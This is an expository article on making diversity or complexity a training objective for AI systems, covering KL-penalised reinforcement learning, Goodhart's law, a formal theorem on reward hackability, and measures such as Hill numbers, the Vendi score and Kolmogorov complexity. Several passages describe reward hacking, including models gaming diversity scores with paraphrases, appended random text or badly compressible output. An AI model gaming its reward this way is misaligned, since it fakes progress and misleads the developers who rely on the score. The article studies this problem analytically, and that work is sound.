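# Diversity and complexity as objectives for AI systems

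## What it means to make diversity or complexity an objective

Developers usually train AI systems to do a task well, such as answering correctly, following an instruction or winning a game. Some researchers and lawmakers also want a system's outputs to be varied, or want AI systems to differ from one another, and a few writers have proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at a rich and complex world. They all treat diversity or complexity as an objective, meaning a quantity that people select, train or require a system to increase. Diversity covers how many kinds of item a set contains, how evenly they occur and how much they differ. Complexity is harder to define briefly, but most definitions start from how long a description of a thing has to be, or how much work it takes to produce the thing.

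In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to recommend a city for travelling, rewarding only the quality of each recommendation. When they asked it 100 times, it named Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. Tokyo is a good answer, so the problem appears only when someone looks at the answers together. The obvious remedy is to reward the model for naming other cities too, and a version trained in roughly that way named 11.

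Diversity is awkward to reward across all tasks because it helps with only some of them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) gives the example of two plus two, where variety doesn't help because the answer is always four. It also describes a model that has to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9 and nearly always tries 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses give it only about a 20% chance of success. More varied guesses would improve its chances.

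### Three roles, and two things that can be diverse

In the travel case, diversity is a term the developer adds to the training reward. The developer watches the results and can reweight the term or stop using it. Training teaches the model to produce variety, but the model need not value it.

A final goal is a much bigger commitment. A system pursues it for its own sake, as in the proposal that a powerful AI should above all be curious about the universe. A system with diversity as its final goal would keep increasing diversity after its developers finished training it, by whatever means it could find.

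A legislature or a company can also make diversity a target by writing a required level into a rule. People and firms are then the optimisers, and they respond to measures too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

A diversity objective must also specify whether it applies to the outputs of one system, including whatever the system brings about in the world, or to the population of systems that people use. Either can be diverse without the other. For example, suppose 100 travel assistants each name only one city, and each names a different one. The population is varied, although each assistant's answers are not. Now suppose they are replaced with 100 copies of a single assistant that spreads its answers evenly over 100 cities. Each copy gives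 varied answers, but all the copies share the same blind spots, so a city that one never mentions is missing from the others too. Rewarding one model for diverse outputs does not make its copies differ from one another.

### Reward, policy and the reference model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and changes to get higher rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers, such as 50% Tokyo, 30% Budapest and 20% Hanoi. A typical training step samples several answers to one question, scores them, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable.

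This procedure doesn't reward variety. A policy's expected reward is the average of its answers' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest single reward. If Tokyo earns 1.0 and the other two cities earn 0.9, the best policy always answers Tokyo, however small the gap. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as trivial that a deterministic policy is optimal in a finite problem of this kind. It also explains why training narrows a model long before it reaches the optimum. Raising the probability of an already common answer concentrates the distribution, while raising that of a rare answer spreads it out. A model that starts out fairly good at the task already gives more probability to the answers that score well, so most updates concentrate the distribution.

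Developers commonly add a counterweight. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for drifting away from it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

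Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last factor, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective in a few lines, by setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

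$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

So the policy reweights the reference probabilities towards answers with higher reward. With the three cities above as the reference policy, $\beta = 1$ gives Tokyo 52.5%, $\beta = 0.1$ gives it 73%, and $\beta = 0.02$ gives it more than 99%. Budapest and Hanoi earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at three to two throughout. An answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero probability whatever its reward. The penalty therefore preserves some of the existing variety but can't create any. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward and that the penalty only works against it, so the penalty needs careful tuning.

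### Maximum, floor and matching

"Make diversity an objective" can mean at least three different instructions, and an argument against one of them may not touch the others.

One way to make diversity an objective is to maximise it. The designer adds a weighted diversity score to the reward, so at equal quality, more diversity always earns a higher reward. The weight determines how much quality the system should give up for a unit of diversity, but the designer doesn't directly set how much diversity results. If the weight is too high, the outputs become random, and if it is too low, the diversity term has almost no effect.

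Another approach is to keep diversity above a minimum. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) does this for control problems such as robotics, seeking the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the choices are) stays above a set level. Because the best policy without this constraint is deterministic, the trained policy's entropy usually ends up at the minimum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weight on entropy adjusts automatically, rising when the policy has become too deterministic and falling when it is too random. Similar controls now exist for language models. Petrenko and colleagues use controllers that hold entropy near a target level, and *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) describes a method for keeping it between a lower and an upper bound.

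For a fixed problem, requiring a minimum diversity score can lead to the same policy as adding a well-chosen reward for each unit of diversity. The two differ when the designer has misjudged something. With a fixed reward per unit, a system that finds an easy way to raise the score will keep raising it without limit. With a minimum, the incentive disappears once the score reaches it. A minimum still isn't safe, because the system can meet it with worthless variety, but the system has no incentive to produce more of that variety than the minimum requires.

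Matching means choosing a distribution and training the model to reproduce it, so too much variety is an error just as too little is. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains the model toward a distribution in which an answer's probability grows in fixed proportion to its reward, so a slightly worse answer becomes only slightly rarer. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses problems where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Its target is the original model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the right ones kept in their original proportions.

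In theory, matching is similar to penalised reward maximisation. When Zhu and colleagues include a reference model, their target has the same form as $\pi^*$ above. Kruszewski and colleagues show that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy under the penalised objective approaches their filtered target as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. Weakening the penalty should therefore preserve all the correct answers, but people don't observe this in trained models.

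The reason seems to be how training measures its distance from the target. Penalised reward maximisation implicitly minimises the reverse KL, which is the KL divergence averaged over the model's own answers. This punishes the model heavily for giving answers that the target forbids, but fairly lightly for never giving some of the answers it permits. The forward KL, which averages over the target's answers instead, punishes these omissions but lets some bad answers through. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network often can't represent the ideal target exactly, but can come very close to giving one correct answer every time. When the penalty is weak, any gain in correctness outweighs closeness to the reference model, so training drifts towards that single answer. In a toy test in *GFlowRL* (2026), where the target had three separate peaks, a standard reward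 maximiser had begun to concentrate on one of them after 500 steps.

Matching also requires the designer to choose which distribution to match, a choice the other two instructions don't require. If the designer chooses the reference model's distribution, the answers that model produces most often will remain the most common, even if there was no good reason for it. For example, if the reference model answered "Tokyo" 90% of the time, a model that matched it perfectly would do the same.

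### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The score rarely measures what people want, although all of this assumes that it does. It is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. In training from human feedback, for example, the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls this signal "at best a proxy objective". Wang and colleagues describe such scores as compressions that map many different behaviours to one number, so a sound proof and a fabricated one may earn the same score.

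Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Marks normally track what students know, but students under enough pressure to score well may cheat, which raises their marks but not their knowledge. Typically, optimizing a proxy measure helps the underlying goal at first and harms it past some point. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to capture, or while harming it.

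Output can score well on a simple measure of diversity or complexity without being diverse or complex in the intended sense. A count of distinct city names includes invented towns. If a text's score depends on how poorly a computer can compress it, random letters score higher than a novel.

### What "without being gamed" requires

Skalse and colleagues turned the worry into a definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

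$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when the true reward scores one higher.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

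That example has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. The main theorem concerns policies that may randomise. Over the set of all such policies, if two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial (giving every policy the same value), then they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically. An unhackable proxy is then just the true objective again, as far as ranking goes. (The paper's abstract puts this more loosely, as requiring one of the rewards to be constant.)

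Randomising matters because it creates intermediate cases. Suppose answers A, B and C are truly worth 0, 1 and 2, and a proxy scores them 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never reverses the order of two single answers. But it does reverse the order of two policies, one that always gives B and one that gives C 80% of the time and A the rest. Their true values are 1 and 1.6, while their proxy values are 1 and 0.8. Since expected reward is linear in how often a policy does each thing, any real difference between two rewards shows up in some mixture like this one.

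The theorem covers rewards for individual actions, so it applies directly to a score for the complexity of each text. It usually doesn't apply directly to a diversity score, because such scores are usually not linear in the policy. For example, a policy that always answers "Tokyo" and one that always answers "Budapest" both have zero diversity, but an even mixture of the two has some. The underlying geometric argument still holds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves, for a wider class of value functions, that two of them must disagree about some pair of policies whenever a small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. This step requires only smoothness, which common diversity scores such as entropy have wherever every answer keeps some probability. A training score that includes a diversity term therefore passes the strict test only if no small change in the model's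 probabilities improves the score while making its answers worse for users. It is hard to believe that any practical score meets this condition.

But the theorem shows less than it may seem to, and the gaps matter for everything that people actually do with such scores.

The impossibility result does not cover every restricted set of policies. For a finite set, Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward always exists, given a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later corrected. This applies to a company choosing among ten finished models by their diversity scores, but it doesn't mean that the company's own score is one of the unhackable proxies. The impossibility still holds if one keeps only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because these sets still contain a continuous range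 of mixtures.

The theorem also doesn't cover limited optimisation. It proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse or that the loss would be large. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments with pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, although any two rewards that rank policies differently count as hackable under the theorem. They also derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall. However, stopping early is not interchangeable with penalising drift from the starting model. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), adding a KL penalty for this drift brought no measurable gain in the true score at a given distance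 from the starting model.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser standard for such cases, counting a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the policy it started from. A diversity bonus could fail the strict definition and comfortably pass this one. The looser test seems more sensible for a term in a training reward, since developers can compare the model before and after training and discard it if it got worse. Nobody is in a position to do that when diversity is a final goal. The system would search a vast range of policies for as long as it operated, with no planned stopping point, and the strict definition is the relevant one under those conditions.

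## How the diversity of outputs is measured

A diversity objective needs a rule that turns a set of outputs into a number. Researchers have proposed dozens of these rules. Two rules can rank the same pair of sets in opposite orders, partly because "diverse" covers more than one property. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) finds the same three properties in fields as different as ecology and energy policy. It calls them variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how much the categories differ).

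Variety, balance and disparity are each insufficient alone. An electricity system that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources has high disparity, but one could reasonably call it less diverse than a system that draws equally on three more similar sources. A habitat with twenty kinds of beetle has more variety than one with fifteen species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but it is less diverse. Measuring variety also requires an earlier judgement about disparity, because an analyst must decide which things are different enough to count separately. The same set of power stations has more variety if wind, solar, hydro, tidal and biomass count as five sources than if they count as one source called renewable energy.

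Stirling combines the three properties in one formula:

$$D = \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of items in category $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between categories $i$ and $j$. Stirling offers this index as a tool for comparing viewpoints. He doubts that there is a single correct way to combine the three properties in an index, since nothing determines how much weight each should get.

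### Word overlap

The simplest measures for text need only the words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and distinct-n, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) writes out along with several relatives, is the share of n-grams in a set of outputs that are different from one another:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

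Long outputs repeat common words, so distinct-n falls with length even when the ideas are just as varied. An adjusted version replaces the denominator with the expected number of different n-grams in $N$ random draws from $V$ possible ones, which is $V(1-(1-1/V)^N)$.

Self-BLEU works from the other direction. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each output $y_i$ with all the other outputs as its references, and then averages:

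$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\ \{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big)$$

A lower value means more diversity.

Neither measure distinguishes a new idea from a new wording. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives two sets of five replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. In one set, every reply means "not much". In the other, one reply is that they missed everything, another is that they missed nothing, and a third asks why they care. Distinct-2 is 0.93 for the monotonous set, where 14 of the 15 word pairs are different, and 1.00 for the varied set, where all 20 are. That gap is far smaller than the difference a reader sees.

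### Entropy and Hill numbers

Once outputs are sorted into categories, such as by the city each one recommends, variety and balance depend only on the share $p_i$ of outputs in each category $i$. The classic summary is Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when every output falls into one category and largest when all categories are equally common.

Entropy is hard to read as an amount of diversity. If a model that gave 10,000 equally common answers now gives only 1,000, it has lost 90% of its answers, but its entropy has fallen by just 25%. Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that entropies are not diversities and that people should convert them into effective numbers. An effective number is the number of equally common, wholly different items that would be as diverse as the set being measured. For Shannon entropy, the effective number is $e^H$, which falls by the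 expected 90% in this example.

Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species, generalise this:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ controls how much rare categories matter. At $q=0$ the formula counts categories and ignores their shares. It is undefined at $q=1$, but approaches $e^H$ as $q$ approaches 1. At $q=2$ it is one divided by the probability that two random draws fall into the same category. As $q$ grows, it approaches one divided by the largest share.

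For example, suppose a model gives ten answers, eight of them Tokyo, one Budapest and one Hanoi. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

- At order 0, the effective number is 3.
- At order 1, $H = 0.639$, so the effective number is about 1.89.
- At order 2, it is $1/(0.64+0.01+0.01)$, or about 1.52.

A second model names Tokyo five times and Budapest five times, so its effective number is 2 at every order. It is less diverse than the first model at order 0 but more diverse at orders 1 and 2.

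Such reversals are common in real data. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold describe a Caribbean reef that lost three coral species between 1996 and 2005 but became more even. Its diversity fell at orders below about 0.3 and rose at higher ones. They recommend plotting the effective number against $q$ instead of choosing one order. But a training reward has to be a single number, so a developer has to choose an order, which determines how much rare answers count.

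### Taking similarity into account

Hill numbers treat any two categories as completely different, so they depend heavily on how people draw the boundaries between categories. Leinster and Cobbold consider a community of three species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If biologists reclassify the largest species as two species of equal size, the Hill number that depends only on the largest share doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, even though the community itself hasn't changed.

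Their remedy is to add a similarity $Z_{ij}$ between each pair of categories, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. They compute

$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j, \qquad D_q^Z = \Big(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The quantity $(Zp)_i$ is the average similarity between an item of category $i$ and a random item from the whole set, so it is high for ordinary items and low for unusual ones. The diversity is the reciprocal of an average of $(Zp)_i$ over the set. When different categories have zero similarity, the formula reduces to the Hill numbers. If the two new species in the example have a similarity of 0.9, the effective number rises only from 1.67 to 1.75.

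Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from individual outputs and don't need categories. The user supplies a function that gives the similarity of any two outputs, with every output 1 similar to itself. The similarities of $n$ outputs form a table $K$ with $n$ rows and columns. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ are never negative and add up to one, and one can read them as the shares of separate directions in which the outputs vary. (The similarity function has to meet a technical condition, positive semidefiniteness, for this to work.) The score is the exponential of their entropy:

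$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi Score is also an effective number. It ranges from 1 when all $n$ outputs are identical to $n$ when they are all completely different. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to other orders $q$.

The two approaches can give very different results on the same data. For example, ten paraphrases of one answer might each have a similarity of 0.9 to every other. A measure that ignores similarity counts them as ten different texts. In Leinster and Cobbold's formula, each paraphrase has an ordinariness of $(1 + 9\times 0.9)/10 = 0.91$, so the diversity is $1/0.91$, or about 1.10, at every order. The Vendi score uses one eigenvalue of 0.91, for what the paraphrases share, and nine of 0.01, for their differences. The entropy of these eigenvalues is 0.50, and its exponential gives a score of about 1.65.

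Together, the nine small eigenvalues raise the Vendi score. With 1,000 such paraphrases it would be about 2.76, while Leinster and Cobbold's measure would stay at 1.11. A system that could choose how many outputs to produce could therefore raise its Vendi score by adding paraphrases, but only slowly.

But this sensitivity is also the Vendi score's main advantage. Friedman and Dieng use toy items that have a similarity of 0.5 if they share only a colour or only a shape. Suppose one set contains a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and another contains two red circles and two blue squares. The average similarity is 0.5 in both sets, so Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives 2 for each. The Vendi score seems right to rate the first set as more diverse, giving it 2.83 and the second 2.

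### Mean distance and determinants

Most current measures for text start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that similar texts lie close together. A common distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The popular choice is then to average the distance over all pairs:

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

Mean pairwise distance is intuitive and takes little compute, but it favours clusters at the extremes over an even spread. If ten points lie on a line from 0 to 1, with five at each end, 25 of the 45 pairs are at distance 1 and the rest at distance 0, so the mean is 25/45, or 0.56. Ten evenly spaced points have a mean of only 0.41. Moving a point slightly to the right takes it further from every point on its left and closer to every point on its right, so the mean rises if more points lie on its left. Moving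 points in the right half to the right therefore raises the mean, as does moving points in the left half to the left, and maximisation ends with two clusters. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) find a similar result for a square in *Measuring Diversity*: the mean for 16 points is highest when four points coincide in each corner. A model whose outputs maximised this measure would give a few opposite stock answers and nothing in between.

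More sophisticated formulas don't automatically escape the problem. Stirling's $D$ has it too, because with equal shares it is just the mean distance times a constant. In Leinster and Cobbold's measure, the result depends on how one converts distance into similarity:

| Measure | Five points at each end | Ten evenly spaced points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Leinster and Cobbold, order 2, similarity $1-d$ | 2.00 | 1.58 |
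| Leinster and Cobbold, order 2, similarity $e^{-10d}$ | 2.00 | 5.45 |

With the steeper conversion, neighbouring points in the even arrangement are only 33% similar, so spreading the points out raises the score. The last two rows use the same data and formula.

The determinant of the similarity table is another measure of diversity, and some developers use it as a training reward. It is the square of the volume that the embeddings span. For two outputs with similarity $s$ it is $1-s^2$, so it falls from 1 to 0 as they become identical. With more outputs, a single exact duplicate makes the determinant zero, however varied the others are. The determinant can also rise when outputs become more similar. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example of three items with similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, for which the determinant is 0.278. Raising the lowest similarity to 0.3 increases the determinant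 to 0.312.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova want a diversity measure to have three properties. Increasing any distance between items should raise the score, replacing a duplicate with an item not already in the set should raise it too, and small changes in distance should cause only small changes in the score. None of the existing measures they examined has all three. The Vendi score, for example, can fall when one item moves away from all the others. They constructed two measures that have all three properties, but computing them is NP-hard, which makes them impractical for large sets. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) has since proved that another measure has the three properties for straight-line distances. These properties don't test whether the distances reflect differences that people care about.

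### Choosing what counts as different

All these formulas depend on a prior choice about what counts as different. Distinct-n treats two words as different if they are spelled differently. Hill numbers require categories, while Leinster and Cobbold's measure and the Vendi score require similarities. An embedding measure requires an embedding model, whose training determines which texts are close. Leinster and Cobbold acknowledge this and write that "diversity is subjective", because it depends on which characteristics people consider important.

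The similarity assumed between species can reverse a comparison of diversity. One example compares butterflies in the canopy and the lower levels of an Ecuadorian rainforest. With every species counted as wholly different, the canopy was at least as diverse at every order. With species of the same genus assigned a similarity of 0.5, the lower levels were more diverse at orders above about 1, because most of the canopy's butterflies belonged to one genus. The value of 0.5 was arbitrary.

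Diversity scores for text also depend on the embedding model. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how many broader domains the topics came from, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. With an embedding model built to capture writing style, the measures couldn't detect diversity of meaning, as expected. More worryingly, mean pairwise distance detected the number of topics reasonably well with one model and poorly with another, although both models aim to capture meaning.

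A scientist can report results under several notions of similarity, but an optimiser increases diversity only as measured by the one the developer has chosen. If an embedding places all Japanese cities close together, a model gets little reward for suggesting Kyoto as well as Tokyo, even if one traveller wants temples and another wants nightclubs.

### How well the measures match human judgement

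Tevet and Berant tested measures of diversity by asking crowdworkers to write sets of replies with either high or low diversity of content, while varying the wording in both cases. Measures based on n-grams were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of set. Models trained to judge sentence similarity did better, but human raters were substantially better than any automatic measure. Raising a model's sampling temperature, which makes its word choices more random, mostly changed the form of the text rather than its meaning.

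These results describe the tools of 2020, but the data remain in use. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses them to test a newer measure, which is based on how improbable each output is according to a language model that has been given the previous ones. The measure was between 3.7% and 21.0% less accurate than a sentence-embedding baseline at separating high-diversity from low-diversity sets. The paper also identifies a flaw in part of the data, where the low-diversity sets paraphrase unusually dramatic story endings. A measure based on improbability can misjudge these sets for reasons unrelated to diversity.

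In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tried to define the differences that matter to users. They call two answers functionally different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Retelling a story with new character names doesn't count. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers using this definition, found that standard similarity scores diverged from human judgement, and trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs instead. To measure a model, they sample $k$ answers to the same prompt and use the classifier to compare each new answer with a random member of every existing class. An answer that matches none of them starts a new class, and the score $\text{distinct}_k$ is the final number of classes.

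Researchers sampled ten answers per prompt from 20 models, and many of the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models, gave fewer than three distinct answers on average. Small models often gave more. As a human baseline, eight of the researchers each answered 100 of the prompts, and their combined answers were more diverse than those of most models. But three leading models roughly matched the humans when repeatedly asked for a different answer with their earlier answers in context. Measured diversity therefore also depends on whether the model produces each answer independently or with its earlier answers in context.

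A count of classes ignores whether the answers are any good, so NoveltyBench has a second score:

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{\sum_{i\in F} u_i\, p^{\,i-1}}{1+p+p^2+\dots+p^{\,k-1}}$$

The sum at the top runs only over $F$, the answers that start a new class, so repeats add nothing to the score. A reward model estimates the quality $u_i$ of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $p=0.8$ is the assumed chance that a user asks for one more answer. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score about 2.2, and ten perfect, distinct answers would score 10. Llama-3.2-1B gave the largest number of distinct answers of any model, 6.74 out of 10, but its utility was only 2.81, compared with 3.27 for GPT-4o, which gave 2.88 distinct answers.

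The main weakness of this measurement is the classifier's accuracy. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, but on 71.0% according to the appendix. Either rate is probably high enough to detect a large gap between models when results are averaged over 1,100 prompts, but too low to rely on the classifier's judgment of an individual pair.

Human ratings are also imperfect. Tevet and Berant found in pilot tests that people rate a varied set as less diverse when its quality is poor, so they told raters to ignore quality. The same effect may appear in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), where three people rated sets of five stories from models trained in different ways. They rated one method 31.25% more diverse than a rival, but the gap was only 10.50% on the automatic measure. The suggested explanation is that raters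 gave the rival lower diversity ratings because its stories were poorer. If so, the human ratings are a worse measure of diversity alone. But people who ask for diverse stories presumably want them to be good too, so the human ratings are closer to what they want.

### Why a valid measure can fail as a target

All these tests check whether a measure correctly ranks sets of outputs from ordinary people, encyclopedias or models not trained on that measure. But an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, including outputs unlike any in the tests. A measure can show a strong correlation on ordinary outputs and still fail completely at the top of the scale, because outputs there were too rare in the tests to affect the correlation.

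Graph Entropy, the measure that did best overall for Su and colleagues, divides each item's distances to all the others by their total, computes the entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up these entropies over all items. On the Wikipedia sentences, its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. But because the formula uses only the shares, shrinking every distance by the same factor doesn't change the score. Ten paraphrases that are all equally far apart get the highest possible score, the same as ten wholly different answers. Items in ordinary text are hardly ever equally far apart, so the benchmark doesn't penalise this flaw. A model trained to maximise Graph Entropy could reach the highest score by producing equally spaced paraphrases.

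Mironov and Prokhorenkova distinguish between using a diversity measure to compare sets and using it as an optimisation target. A measure fails at comparison if it ranks two given sets wrongly, and at optimisation if its maximum is at a set that isn't diverse. Any measure that fails at optimisation also fails at some comparison, but a measure can fail at some comparisons and still work for optimisation. For example, the smallest distance between any two items is poor for comparing sets, since one duplicate reduces it to zero. But maximising it spreads the items out by pushing the closest ones apart, so it is a better target than the mean distance, even though the mean distance describes many ordinary sets reasonably well.

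That analysis assumes meaningful points in a limited space, such as the unit square. A language model can also move its outputs to places where the embedding no longer reflects meaning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that irrelevant, malformed, needlessly long or superficially different answers can all exploit a reward for diversity alone. In one experiment in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), a diversity bonus on all answers, right or wrong, made the answers much longer and severely reduced test performance. Chen and colleagues saw a model learn to solve a maths problem correctly and then append random text. A better formula wouldn't fix this, because random text is far from other random text in the embedding. The same problem applies to learned judges such as NoveltyBench's classifier. Its accuracy on 100 ordinary pairs doesn't show how accurate it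 would be on answers that a model had learned to write because the classifier labels them as different.

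## How complexity is measured

Diversity is a property of a set, but a single text, picture or world can be complex. People use "complex" in two senses. A page of random letters is complex because nobody can describe it briefly, and a living cell is complex because its many parts work together. Anyone who wants an AI system to aim at a complex world presumably means the organised kind, but randomness scores highest on the measures that are easiest to compute.

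Three files, each a million bits long, show how the main measures of complexity differ. One contains only zeros, another records a million coin flips, and the third contains the first million binary digits of pi.

### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the file and then stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed programming language and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. In Python, 16 characters are enough to print a million zeros, and about 100 are enough for the digits of pi. The shortest program for the coin flips is almost certainly about as long as one that contains the whole file. There are far fewer short programs than long files, so fewer than one file in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Random files therefore have the highest Kolmogorov complexity.

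The analyst has to choose a programming language in which to measure complexity. Changing the language alters every file's complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters for a million-bit file. For a two-sentence chatbot answer, though, the translation program could be longer than the answer, and the choice of language could determine which of two answers counts as more complex.

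A worse problem is that no program can calculate $K$ for every file. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing whether any shorter program that is still running will eventually print the same file, and no general method can determine that. Even proving that a specific file has high complexity is usually impossible. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit, and the system can't prove that any specific file's complexity is above it. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, although nearly all long files exceed it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that the definition is still useful because it turns vague claims such as "most strings have no pattern" into theorems.

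In practice, researchers use the size of the file after compression with a standard program such as gzip. This gives an upper limit on $K$ (apart from the fixed length of the decompressor), but the limit can be very loose. The million zeros take up 125,000 bytes, and gzip reduces them to under 200. It can't shorten the coin flips or pi, because it detects repeated sequences but not mathematical structure. The compressed size therefore overstates the complexity of pi about a thousandfold. A system rewarded for producing files that compress badly could earn the maximum reward by generating them with a 100-character program.

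### Describing only the regularities

One way to exclude randomness is to describe only the part of an object that isn't random. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. A closely related measure, sophistication, makes the idea exact. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, explain it as a description in two steps. The first step describes a set $S$ of files, and the second says which member of the set is $x$, which takes $\log_2|S|$ bits. Only the first step counts towards the score:

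$$\text{soph}_c(x) = \min_{S \ni x}\{K(S) : K(S) + \log_2|S| \le K(x) + c\}$$

The condition requires the two steps together to be at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest description of $x$.

For the coin flips, the best set is "all files of a million bits". That set has a very short description, so their sophistication is close to zero. For the zeros and for pi, the set can contain only the file itself, and its description is about as long as the short program that prints the file. All three files therefore score low. Objects with many regularities that don't follow from a short rule score highest.

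Mathematicians have proved that highly sophisticated files exist, but nobody can identify one. Aaronson and colleagues also show that a short program that uses random numbers will almost never produce one. This is because, for a given output, one can take $S$ to be all the outputs that the program was about equally likely to produce, and the program itself gives a short description of that set. By this standard, cream swirling into coffee is never complex, because a simple rule plus chance produces the swirls. The argument assumes unlimited computing time, which suggests that a useful measure has to limit the time.

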